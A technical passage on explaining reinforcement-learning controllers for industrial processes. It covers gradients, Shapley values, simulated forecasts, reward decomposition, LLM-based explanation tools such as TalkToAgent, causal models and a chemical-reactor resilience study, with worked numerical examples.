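A gradient measures how strongly the action responds to a very small change in an input. Engineers often average its size over $N$ states to rank the inputs:

$$g_j(s)=\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s_j}\right|, \qquad G_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_j(s_i)$$

Explaining a policy by its gradients requires access to the network and a policy whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. Standard software computes all the gradients in one pass. Engineers also have to put the inputs on comparable scales, because a response per bar of pressure can't be compared directly with a response per cubic metre of air.

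Gradients can fail entirely to show the reason for an action. For example, the readable rule for the heated tank is $u = 280 + 7\,(20 - T^{\mathrm{in}}) + 20\,(60 - T)$, with the heat capped at 500 kW. If the inlet falls to 15 °C and the tank to 50 °C, the rule gives 515 kW, which the cap reduces to 500 kW. A small change in either temperature would leave the heat at 500 kW, so both gradients are zero, although the two low temperatures are the only reason the heat is at its maximum. The gradients are also zero for a compressor that is either on or off, except exactly at the switching point.

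A variant called Input × Gradient multiplies each signed gradient by the value of its input, so the score depends on the zero point of the measuring scale. With the same rule and the same water temperature, the tank's inlet temperature in normal operation scores −140 in degrees Celsius and about −2,052 in kelvin.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the current action and an average one.

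The calculation needs the action for every combination of inputs:

| Inputs at tonight's values | Compressor load |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 40% |
| Pressure only | 50% |
| Forecast only | 55% |
| Both | 75% |

Each input's credit is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{pressure}}=\tfrac12\big[(50-40)+(75-55)\big]=15$$

$$\phi_{\text{forecast}}=\tfrac12\big[(55-40)+(75-50)\big]=20$$

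The credits sum to 35 points, the full change from 40 to 75 per cent. On their own, the two inputs would add 10 and 15 points. The other 10 points appear only when the pressure is low and the forecast is also high, and the method splits them equally between the inputs.

With more inputs, the average runs over all the orders in which they could arrive. If $F$ is the set of inputs and $v(S)$ is the action with only the inputs in $S$ at their present values, then

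$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

A neural network can't run with an input missing, so evaluating the policy on pressure alone requires substitute values for the forecast. SHAP usually takes these values from a set of other states, called the background data, runs the policy with each one and averages the results. Engineers therefore have to choose the background data as well as the state they want to explain.

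Computing time is also a difficulty, because $n$ inputs have $2^n$ combinations. Seven inputs give 128, but the 22 inputs of the ore-crushing optimiser that Darm and colleagues studied give about 4.2 million. KernelSHAP, which works with any policy, samples the combinations and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. DeepSHAP uses the network's structure to approximate the answer faster.

These approximations seem good enough for control problems. Engelhardt and colleagues tested KernelSHAP on policies for a simulated lunar lander and five simulated robots, with 8 to 27 inputs. They compared small background sets with one of 1,000 states and found that as few as five states kept the error below the natural spread of the SHAP values. Choosing the states by clustering worked better than choosing them at random. The background data came from the policy's own runs, so the experiment shows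 that the values are stable for a given source of data, but not which source a plant should use.

### A compressed-air system

The most complete application to an industrial process is probably *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, in which Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) apply all three methods to one policy. The process is the compressed-air supply of a tool factory, which has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. Bezold and colleagues recorded its operation every five seconds for about two weeks and used the data to set up a simulator.

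The simulator follows the ideal gas law. If the compressors deliver 50 litres (1 per cent of the storage volume) more than the factory draws, the pressure rises by 1 per cent. The policy receives the pressure, the current level of each compressor, and a forecast of demand one, three or five steps ahead, which covers at most 25 seconds.

The reward is the negative of three costs:

$$R=-\left(C_{\text{energy}}+\alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)+P_{\text{switching}}\right)$$

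The first term of the reward is the price of the electricity. The second penalises pressure above a reference value, with $\alpha$ as its weight. The third applies when the fixed-speed compressor switches on and off more often per hour than its manufacturer allows. None of them penalises low pressure, so a policy that left every compressor off would get the best possible score. The trained policy does raise output when the pressure is low, presumably because the simulator enforces a minimum pressure in some other way.

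The policy is a neural network with two layers of 128 units and a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from one time step to the next. Bezold and colleagues explained the policy in three steps.

They first varied the inputs by hand, fixing the pressure at five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and sweeping the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. With a single compressor, the output rose smoothly with the forecast. With three, it rose in jumps as more compressors started, much as engineers would schedule them. The check deliberately covered extreme cases, and three of the five pressures were above the system's 8 bar limit.

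Next, they averaged gradients over 800 random states. Pressure had the most influence in every version of the system, followed by the first forecast value. The compressors' current levels had little influence.

They then computed SHAP values for 120 states against a background of 1,024 random ones. Pressure again ranked first, usually followed by the first forecast value. Low pressure and a high forecast both pushed the output up, as they should. In the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast, however, SHAP ranked the first compressor's level above the forecast, while the gradients ranked it below. Both rankings can be correct, because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change in an input, while SHAP compares the present state with the whole background.

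Bezold and colleagues also examined a policy after only five rounds of training. Its most influential input was the level of the first compressor, ahead of the pressure. A strange attribution can therefore be a sign that training has gone wrong. Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well, so engineers first need other evidence of its performance.

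On one representative day of recorded demand, the trained policy used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller, mainly by keeping the pressure lower. This result is promising, but the evidence is weak because it covers only one day, comes from the same recordings that Bezold and colleagues used to set up the simulator, and depends on the simulator's accuracy. The policy did not run on the real compressors, and no operator saw the explanations.

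The explanations also have limitations that would matter in a control room. The SHAP values refer to the sum of all the policy's outputs. If the policy raises one variable-speed compressor by 30 points and lowers the other by 30, the sum doesn't change, so an operator can't use the SHAP values to find out why the second compressor slowed down. The size of a SHAP value also depends on how widely the sampled states vary. If the random states cover a much wider range of pressure than occurs in the factory, pressure will look more important than it is in daily operation.

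### A production scheduler

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy that schedules production for a large German maker of household appliances. One station makes eight types of semi-finished product, a limited buffer stores them, and four assembly stations finish them. The policy chooses which type to make next, in lots of 50. Its reward mainly discourages shortages and secondarily discourages changeovers between products.

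Before computing any attributions, Fischer and colleagues wrote down what they expected to find. High demand for a product and low stock of it should count in favour of making it. Having just made the product should also count in its favour, because continuing to make it avoids a changeover. If the attributions don't match these expectations, either the policy is faulty or the engineers have overlooked something about the factory. The researchers applied this procedure to 103 decisions on synthetic data, using DeepSHAP and Input × Gradient.

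Writing expectations down first is good practice, and it produces explanations in terms a production planner already uses. But the expectations are easy to satisfy. They are met even if having just made a product counts against making it again, provided another product is running short. The test is strict only if engineers decide in advance whether the last product made or the shortage should have more influence in a given state. For example, at one point product 5 had no unmet demand, while product 8 had a small stock and a shortage score of 1.1. In that state the policy should switch, and it did.

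Fischer and colleagues also had to rebuild the policy's neural network, because the explanation software couldn't handle the original. Anyone who does this at a plant should first check that the copy returns the same actions as the original.

### Sensors that move together

SHAP usually fills in each missing input as if it were independent of the others, but many measurements in a plant move together. Suppose a compressor system has two pressure gauges that always agree, and the policy uses only the first. When both gauges drop, the policy raises the load from 40 to 60 per cent. The usual method attributes all 20 points of the increase to the first gauge and none to the second, which correctly describes the policy.

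To compute the attribution, the method has to run the policy on states in which one gauge is low and the other normal. If training never included such a state, it didn't determine how the network should respond to it. A different network might behave identically in the plant but return erratic values for these states, and the method would use those values in the attribution.

Heating systems have many inputs of this kind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a simulation of a house and then used it to control the heat pump and floor valves of the real, occupied house. They note that both operators and occupants of such buildings need explanations. Their general design includes outdoor temperature, solar radiation, month and hour among the inputs. If SHAP fills these in independently,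 it will run the policy on combinations such as a freezing afternoon in July or bright sunshine at midnight.

Conditional Shapley values address this by filling in only values that fit the known readings. If one gauge is low, the other must be low too. Knowing either gauge then gives a load of 60 per cent, so each receives

$$\tfrac12\big[(60-40)+(60-60)\big]=10$$

Conditional values avoid the impossible states, but they give the second gauge half the credit even though the policy ignores it. An operator who sees this would expect trouble if the second gauge failed, although the policy would act the same way. Conditional values also require a statistical model of how the plant's measurements vary together, and errors in that model affect the result.

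The usual version is better when an operator asks about a failed instrument, and the conditional version is better when the operator asks what state of the plant the policy responded to. Causal Shapley values also require knowing which variables affect which, so engineers need a reliable diagram of the process. It may be enough to treat two gauges on the same pipe as one input called "pressure" and give it the full 20 points.

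### The choice of baseline

SHAP always explains a difference from something. In the compressor example, it explains why the load is 75 per cent instead of 40. Now suppose the engineers take their background data only from busy shifts, when the load averages 70 per cent. Tonight's pressure with typical busy-shift forecasts might give 80 per cent, and tonight's forecast with typical busy-shift pressures might give 65. The credits are then

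$$\phi_{\text{pressure}}=\tfrac12\big[(80-70)+(75-65)\big]=10$$

$$\phi_{\text{forecast}}=\tfrac12\big[(65-70)+(75-80)\big]=-5$$

Changing the baseline has turned the forecast from the main reason for a high load into a reason for a lower one, although the policy, the readings and the action are the same. Both answers are right, because tonight's forecast is high for the week but low for a busy shift. An operator who doesn't know the baseline will probably misread the chart. A display could use a baseline the operator recognises, such as the state of the plant ten minutes ago, so that the credits explain what has changed since then.

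### Memory

Suppose the compressor policy has a memory. At the same pressure reading, it sets 75 per cent if the pressure has been falling for five minutes and 60 per cent if the pressure has only just started to fall. An attribution that covers only the present readings can't explain the 15-point difference.

Bezold and colleagues call their policy Markovian, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. This seems inconsistent with their use of an LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Their attributions cover the pressure, the forecast and the compressor levels, but not the LSTM's memory, and the paper doesn't explain what the memory contained when they computed the attributions.

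Engineers could count the memory as an additional input, but then part of the credit would go to numbers with no physical meaning. They could also give credit to past readings. With seven inputs every five seconds, the last five minutes contain 420 readings, many of them nearly identical to their neighbours, which makes the problem of correlated inputs much worse. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers faster approximations that account for how states depend on one another over time. These reduce the computation needed but don't make 420 credits easier to read.

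An input's SHAP value can also change abruptly from one moment to the next, and Engelhardt and colleagues caution against reading too much into these jumps. An operator watching a live chart of SHAP values might mistake a jump for a change in the plant.

### Saliency maps and untested reasons

For policies that work from images, researchers often show attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the action. People can easily infer a reason for the action from these parts without testing it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that interpreted saliency maps. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the policy's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments.

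Atrey and colleagues tested some explanations on video games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Policies often open a gap in the wall and send the ball through it. The gap lights up on the saliency map, so people say the policy has learned to aim at gaps. If so, the gap should light up wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, however, the highlighting did not follow the gap consistently and depended on where on the screen the gap was.

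In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. When Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, the policy's performance fell by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. They also found no meaningful link between how close an enemy was and how strongly the map highlighted it, although there had seemed to be one when they watched the game. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, which researchers then have to test.

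This criticism applies less to a controller with seven named inputs, because a pressure reading has a fixed meaning, while a highlighted patch of screen could mean many things. But it is just as easy to infer the wrong reason from an attribution. Bezold and colleagues conclude from the credit assigned to the forecast that the policy anticipates demand, but this credit shows only that the forecast affects the output. To test whether the policy prepares for a rise in demand, engineers can delay the rise by 10 seconds in the forecast and check whether the compressor also starts later. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated tests of this kind work poorly on policies with memory, because earlier tests affect later ones. Engineers would have to reset the memory before each test.

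### Checking an attribution

Changing inputs by hand is also a good way to check the other two methods. If SHAP attributes 20 of the 35 points to the forecast, replacing tonight's forecast with ordinary ones should lower the load substantially, and in the example it falls from 75 to 50 per cent. If the load had stayed at 75, engineers would have reason to distrust the attribution. The replacement values must also be plausible, or the check has the same fault as the method it is testing.

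An attribution can correctly show which inputs drive a policy's action without showing which ones affect the result. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) calls earlier uses of Shapley values in RL "incorrect or incomplete". *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates explanations of the policy's behaviour, the outcome it achieves and its prediction of future reward. For example, a sensor reading that determines which of two identical compressors starts would get a large attribution for the action but almost none for the energy bill.

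Engelhardt and colleagues compared each input's importance for the action with its importance for performance. Inputs that were important for one were usually important for the other, but there were exceptions, particularly where a small change in action could cause complete failure. Averaging importance across states makes this mismatch worse. If a reading changes the load by 80 points in one state out of a thousand and has no effect otherwise, its average importance is 0.08 points, so it will rank near the bottom even if that one state is an emergency.

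In *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare how much each input contributes to different possible actions. This could help explain, for example, why the policy started the second compressor instead of the third.

### What an operator learns from an attribution

An attribution is most useful to an operator when a sensor fails. When the heated tank's broken inlet thermometer read 5 °C, the controller added 105 kW of heat. With normal operation as the baseline, SHAP would attribute all of it to the inlet reading. An operator who sees this knows which thermometer to check, but can't tell from the attribution that the reading is false, because it would be the same if the water really were at 5 °C.

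The chart of input contributions also contains no forecast. It shows the same 15 points for pressure and 20 for demand for the compressor whether the pressure is about to recover or will keep falling because a pipe has burst. The operator learns which inputs the policy responded to but not what should happen next, so they can't tell from the chart whether the action is working.

An attribution also does not show where the policy's competence ends. SHAP credits add up to the change in the action in every state, including states far outside the policy's training data, so the chart looks just as tidy when the policy is extrapolating badly. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* treats operators' acceptance as a requirement for industrial use and the problem as broader than explaining individual actions.

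*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports one definition of explainability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's output. By that standard, varying the inputs by hand may serve operators better than SHAP, even though it is the crudest of the three methods. SHAP lists how much each input contributed to one action after the policy has taken it. Varying the inputs gives response curves, like those Bezold and colleagues drew, which show the forecast at which the next compressor will start for a given pressure. An operator could learn a few such curves in training and use them to predict the policy's next action, as long as the policy's memory doesn't shift the curves much.

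## Explaining a trained policy by predicted consequences and alternatives

When a controller unexpectedly reduces the steam, an operator wants to know how the tank temperature will change and why the controller didn't keep the steam constant. Feature attributions and response curves don't provide either answer, because they describe only the policy and not the process it controls. Both answers require a model of the plant, usually the simulator in which engineers trained the policy.

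*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that present expected outcomes as future states and 10 that present them as future rewards. Operators can compare a forecast temperature with the trend on their screen. A forecast reward is harder to use, though it becomes more informative once engineers split it into parts.

### Simulating the next half hour

To produce a forecast, engineers copy the present state of the plant into the simulator and let the policy choose an action there. The simulator computes the next state, the policy responds to it, and the two take turns until the forecast is long enough:

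$$\hat a_k=\pi(\hat s_k),\qquad \hat s_{k+1}=f(\hat s_k,\hat a_k)$$

Here $f$ is the simulator, and hats mark simulated values. If the policy has a memory, the engineers have to copy that too, or the simulated policy may act differently from the installed one even at the first step.

Suppose the water entering the heated tank warms from 20 to 25 °C, and a neural policy whose actions match the readable rule from earlier sections cuts the heat from 280 to 245 kW. An attribution would trace the cut to the inlet temperature. The simulated trajectory shows the tank staying at 60 °C, so the operator can see that the cut won't cool the tank.

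This forecast assumes that the inlet stays at 25 °C. If the water cools again after ten minutes, the policy will restore the heat, contrary to the forecast, even though the policy and the simulator both worked correctly. A display should therefore show what the forecast assumes about disturbances.

When disturbances are random, a single predicted trajectory can mislead operators. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method by van der Waa and colleagues (2018) that simulates the most probable future after a given action. If 95 of 100 simulated runs keep the tank near 60 °C and five reach 90 °C, the most probable future looks safe. A plot that also includes the hottest run would serve an operator better.

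A team can avoid the simulator by having the program learn to forecast during training. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, recorded which states a policy expected to visit while it was learning the value of its actions. They also proved that one cannot, in general, recover these expectations from the learned values alone, because very different futures can add up to the same total reward. A team that wants such forecasts without a simulator therefore has to plan for them before training.

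### Comparing two actions

The operator may ask why the policy didn't leave the heat at 280 kW when the inlet warmed. The answer depends on how long the heat would have stayed at that level.

If the simulator holds 280 kW for one minute and then returns control to the policy, the tank warms to 60.5 °C and is back at 60.3 °C a minute later, so the alternative looks harmless. If the simulator holds 280 kW for half an hour, the tank reaches 64.8 °C. The squared temperature error added up over those 30 minutes is about 0.4 for the first alternative and about 425 for the second.

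An operator who is thinking of switching to manual needs to compare the policy with an alternative sustained over time. Many explanation methods compare the effects of changing a single action, because they use a critic's value $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward expected after taking action $a$ once and following the policy from then on. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier counterfactual methods also typically change the action at a single time step. Their tool holds the alternative for as long as the user specifies.

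The choice of alternative also matters, because almost any sensible action looks good compared with shutting off the steam. An operator learns most from the comparison when the alternative is something they would have done, such as leaving the heat where it was or making the move that the old PID loop would have made.

### Splitting the reward into parts

A comparison of future states shows that two actions lead to different results, but not which difference made the policy prefer one of them. Reward decomposition addresses this by keeping the parts of the reward separate. If $C$ is the set of components, the value of an action is the sum of its component values:

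$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a)$$

Take a compressed-air system whose reward penalises energy use, overpressure and frequent switching. Action A speeds up a compressor that is already running. Action B starts a fixed-speed compressor, which uses a little less energy for the same air but delivers more than the factory needs. With invented values, the comparison is:

| Reward component | Action A | Action B | A minus B |
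|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Overpressure | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Switching | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −5 | −7 | +2 |

The policy rates A 2 points higher because A gains 3 points on pressure and switching combined and loses 1 on energy. Researchers call the last column a reward difference explanation. A shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here avoiding overpressure is enough, since it gains 2 points and only 1 is lost on energy. The operator could therefore read "A avoids overpressure but uses slightly more energy".

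The table also helps people question the reward. If electricity became three times as expensive, the energy values would be −12 and −9, and the two actions would tie at −13. An engineer who thinks the reward underrates energy can see roughly how much the weight would have to change to alter the choice between these two actions. However, the installed policy would keep choosing A until someone retrained it.

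Reward decomposition started as a way to speed up learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes how van Seijen and colleagues trained a separate value function for each component of the reward in 2017, because a component often depends on only a few of the inputs, which makes its value function easier to learn. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed using the components as explanations. The value functions can share most of a neural network, and splitting the reward did not make learning noticeably worse in a simulated highway task.

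All the component values have to be calculated for the same future behaviour. Suppose the program learns the energy value separately, as if every later decision would minimise energy use alone. It might then score A at −3 for energy instead of −4, since a controller that ignored pressure could save more. The components would add up to −4 instead of the policy's actual expected value of −5, and the explanation would understate the energy use.

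Component values remain in units of reward. An overpressure value of −3 might mean a brief spike or an hour slightly above the reference pressure, and changing the penalty weight changes the number without changing the plant. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that such explanations may help laypeople see how objectives influence decisions, but that they need further steps before anyone can act on them. For an operator, the most useful step is probably to show the forecast pressure next to the score.

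### TalkToAgent

Each of these methods answers a different question, and an operator can't be expected to know which one to run. TalkToAgent, which Kim and colleagues published in September 2025, lets the user type a question and has language models select the method. It divides the work among five language-model agents, all of which run on GPT-4.1 by default:

1. The coordinator reads the question, picks an explanation tool and fills in details such as the time and the pump voltage. If no tool fits, it returns an error.
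2. The coder writes a short program if the tool needs one, for example to split the reward into components or to imitate a different controller.
3. The evaluator checks whether the program does what the user asked.
4. If the program fails or the evaluator rejects it, the debugger suggests a correction and the coder tries again.
5. The explainer describes the resulting plots in a short text, using a description of the process.

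One tool computes Shapley values for the inputs. A second runs the simulator forward and splits the expected reward by component and by time, which requires no retraining. The other three simulate alternatives.

The simplest alternative holds one or more actions at chosen values for a period. The next one handles vague requests such as "be more cautious" by smoothing the policy's action sequence with a factor $\alpha$:

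$$a^{\text{new}}_t=a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}+\alpha\left(a^{\text{old}}_t-a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}\right)$$

Suppose the policy raises a pump from 4 to 6 volts and keeps it there. With $\alpha=0.3$, the pump moves to 4.6, then 5.0, then 5.3 volts. With $\alpha=1.5$, it jumps to 7, drops to 5.5 and returns to about 6.3. For an "opposite" request, a related formula reflects the action around its starting value, which gives 2 volts. As written, the formula smooths the actions the policy originally took. A more cautious controller would produce different water levels and respond to them, so the simulated version only approximates it.

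For the last kind of alternative, the coder writes a whole replacement policy, but only a simple rule-based one, such as an on-off controller. It refuses requests for PID or MPC. This is a serious gap for a plant, where people would most want to compare a learned policy with the PID loop or MPC it replaced.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on one simulated process, the quadruple tank, a standard benchmark in control engineering. Two pumps feed four tanks, the upper two drain into the lower two, and the controller has to keep the levels in the lower tanks at their setpoints. Each pump affects both of these levels, and a level sometimes moves the wrong way before it recovers. The setpoints changed every 800 seconds.

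They first wrote 90 questions and measured how often the coordinator chose the right tool, repeating the test ten times. They ran it with and without a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Language model | Correct tool, with examples (%) | Correct tool, without examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7 | 85.0 |

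Most mistakes involved questions that fit more than one tool, such as a request to keep the same action. GPT-4.1 filled in the details correctly every time. These figures are good, but they measure only whether the system ran the right analysis. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, and an operator in a hurry may ask much vaguer ones.

In a second test, Kim and colleagues requested ten replacement policies, seven times each, and allowed up to ten attempts at writing each program. They sorted the errors into four kinds. Value errors came from lists of numbers with the wrong size or shape, attribute errors mostly from calls to functions that didn't exist, and type errors from mixing incompatible kinds of data. The fourth kind was hallucinations, programs that ran but ignored part of the request, such as an instruction to set a pump to its maximum whenever a level was low. The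 debugger reduced both attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same value error. These results depend on the evaluator, itself a language model, because any wrong program it accepted would count as a success.

Kim and colleagues themselves judged the explanations and report no test with operators or other users. The sample answers are readable and mostly specific. One is that the policy moves pump 1 mainly in response to the error in tank 2, and pump 2 mainly in response to tank 1. Another, to a question about the policy's long-run aim, is that it first reduces the large error in tank 2 and then balances both levels.

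The "long run" here is short because the policy acts every 20 seconds with a discount factor of 0.9. A reward 200 seconds away counts 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 800 seconds away about 1.5 per cent. An operator who read the answer as a plan for the next hour would misunderstand the policy.

In another example, an on-off controller replaced the policy for 200 seconds and performed worse. The requested rule linked pump 1 to the level in tank 1, although the trained policy uses pump 1 mainly for tank 2. The poor result may come from pairing pump 1 with the wrong tank rather than from on-off control itself. The system's answer attributes the result to aggressive switching and omits the pairing as a possible cause.

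### Fluent but false explanations

The plots in TalkToAgent come from ordinary software and are reproducible. The language model adds the text, which can vary between runs and may include claims the plots don't support. For a question about "opposite" control, Kim and colleagues report in their main text that the change immediately reduced the wrong-way movement of one level and worsened that of the other. The sample answer to what appears to be the same question is that the change made both worse. Both accounts refer to the coupling between the tanks, and a reader can't tell from the wording which is right.

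Errors in the tools also carry over into the text the language model writes. Kim and colleagues note that their published Shapley values changed slightly after they corrected a programming error. The change did not affect their conclusions, but the language model had described the earlier values just as fluently.

In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models base such explanations on the data or on what they already know. They asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain 47 failures of a policy crossing a frozen lake and 44 failures of one landing a spacecraft. Both tasks are well-known teaching problems. They then disguised the landing task by removing its name and reversing the order of the state variables.

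With the landing task disguised, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 gave less correct explanations but scored as well or better on the other measures, including helpfulness and coherence. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure, including correctness. The results suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had partly relied on remembered facts about the task. GPT-5 did the scoring and may have favoured its own answers, although one of the researchers read all the explanations as a check. The changes were fairly small, and newer models may behave differently.

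A real plant resembles the disguised task more than the original, because a language model's training data probably contains little or nothing about that particular unit. The quadruple tank appears in many publications. Some of the sensible process knowledge in TalkToAgent's answers may come from them, and the model would have less to draw on for an unusual reactor. Adding every manual to the prompt may not solve this, because Suntharamoorthy and colleagues found that prompts with full documentation of the task produced worse explanations overall than short ones.

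In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compared step-by-step prompting, a search over possible explanations, and fine-tuning. They warn that language models' explanations often lack logical consistency. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues conclude that language models shouldn't be the only source of explanations and call for structured explanations that people can verify.

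Such a structure could simply require the language model to break its answer into small claims, each with a variable, a direction and a time, such as "level 1 rises above its setpoint within 100 seconds". Ordinary software could then compare each claim with the simulated trajectory and delete the false ones. This check wouldn't catch a wrong cause, because a trajectory shows that a level rose but not why. Engineers could test some causes by changing the simulation. For example, if the stated cause is the coupling between the tanks, they can remove the coupling and see whether the effect disappears.

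Fixed sentences are safer still, because the system can't invent a reason. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) turned component values into charts and template sentences for a robot arm that grasps objects and a flying robot that lands. Templates can't handle unexpected questions, but that seems an acceptable limitation in a control room, where the same ten or twenty questions probably cover most situations.

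### Causal models

A causal model is a diagram with arrows showing which variables affect which, and an equation for each arrow. In a compressed-air system, the compressor load determines how much air flows into the storage, the inflow and the demand determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the overpressure penalty. Software follows the arrows from the load to the reward to explain why the policy raised the load, and reports that more load means more air, which keeps the pressure up when demand rises. To explain why the policy didn't lower the load, the software puts the lower value into the equations and reports how the later variables would change.

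A simulator could produce the same numbers as a causal diagram, but the diagram also shows the path from the action to the result, which is closer to how operators reason about a plant. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, had people supply the diagram and learned the equations while the policy trained. *CausalXRL* (2026) also uses causal graphs to explain decisions, at several levels of detail, and includes a quantitative test of fidelity.

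Learning the equations from plant records is risky, for the same reason that re-identifying an MPC's model can require plant tests. If the controller always adjusts the heat to cancel changes in the inlet temperature, the tank stays at 60 °C, and the learned equations may show no effect of heat. Including the inlet temperature in the equations doesn't help, since it always moves with the heat. Training in a simulator avoids this, because the policy tries varied actions there, but the equations then describe the simulator.

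An older system, described in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), uses causal knowledge before the action instead of afterwards to help operators recover a chemical plant from a malfunction. An automated planner reasons from qualitative knowledge about the plant, and an RL program tries out procedures on a dynamic simulator to find the valve settings. Operators receive the procedure with the reasoning and knowledge behind it. Because they carry out the procedure themselves, they can reject bad reasoning before acting on it.

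### Resilience in a chemical reactor

The styrene reactor mentioned earlier, where a learned policy decides when to inject cold diluent, shows how consequences can enter through the reward. In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, until the temperature is out of control. Cold diluent stops this but disrupts production. In *Resilience-based explainable reinforcement learning in chemical process safety*, Szatmári, Horváth and colleagues (2024) trained the policy with resilience as its reward.

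Resilience is the ability of a plant to withstand an upset, limit the damage and recover. Engineers commonly measure it as the share of normal performance $P_0$ that the plant maintains over a period $T$:

$$R=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\frac{P(t)}{P_0}\,dt$$

Suppose an injection stops production for 10 of the next 100 hours, giving a resilience of 0.9. A runaway stops it for all 100 hours, giving a resilience of zero. If the chance of a runaway without injection is $p$, waiting has an expected resilience of $1-p$, so a policy that maximises resilience will inject once $p$ exceeds 10 per cent. An operator may find that threshold too high because the measure includes lost production but not the danger to people nearby.

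Alongside Shapley values, Szatmári and colleagues used a decision tree that shows which reactor states lead to an injection. They compared the tree's boundary with established criteria for recognising a runaway, which is a valuable check because the criteria come from reactor theory and not from the policy's training. They conclude that people can follow the policy's decisions. Both methods explain what the policy responds to, but an operator who wants to know how hot the reactor would have become without the diluent would still need a simulated trajectory.

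The group has continued this work. In *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*, Kummer lists a 2025 paper on decision support in hierarchical chemical process control and a 2026 paper on agents that take runaway criteria into account. He names a laboratory pilot plant as future work, so the group still has to show that its policies and explanations work on real equipment.

### When the simulator is wrong

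Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation model may not be available in practice. If a plant has one but engineers also used it to train the policy, the policy and its explanation will contain the same errors.

An explanation based on an outdated simulator can lead an operator to reject the right action. In the fouled heat exchanger, opening the valve by 1 per cent used to raise the temperature by 2 °C but now raises it by 1.4 °C. The operator wants a rise of 10 °C, and the policy opens the valve by 5 per cent. The old simulator predicts a rise of exactly 10 °C, so the action looks right. If the operator asks why the policy didn't open the valve by 7.1 per cent, the simulator predicts a rise of about 14 °C, and the alternative looks like a bad mistake. On the real exchanger, the policy's action raises the temperature by 7 °C and the operator's alternative raises it by about 10 °C.

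Reward decomposition doesn't help here, because it would use the same wrong gain to calculate a large temperature-error penalty for the operator's alternative. A learned critic has the same weakness, since it was trained in the same simulator.

Comparing past forecasts with what happened will reveal the wrong gain after a few moves, but this checks only the forecasts for actions the policy took. Nobody opened the valve by 7.1 per cent, so the plant has no record to test that forecast against. Alternatives are also more likely to fall outside the conditions in which engineers have tested the simulator, because the policy rarely takes the plant there. A forecast for an unusual manual intervention therefore deserves less confidence than one for the policy's own action, even when both appear on the same plot.

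Engineers can reduce the shared error by using a separate model for explanations and regularly refitting it to recent plant data. With the corrected gain, this model would forecast a rise of 7 °C for the policy's action and 10 °C for the operator's. The explanation would then reveal the policy's mistake instead of justifying it. The engineers could also run both models and alert the operator when their forecasts disagree.

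### Forecasts that cause the action

MPC computes a forecast to choose an action, so the predicted trajectory is part of what causes that action. With a neural policy, separate software produces the forecast, and the policy would choose the same action without it.

A wrong model therefore affects the two explanations differently. On the fouled exchanger, an MPC's forecast of 10 °C is wrong, but it still explains the controller's action, because the controller opened the valve by 5 per cent on the basis of that forecast. With the neural policy, the same forecast describes only what would have happened in the simulator.

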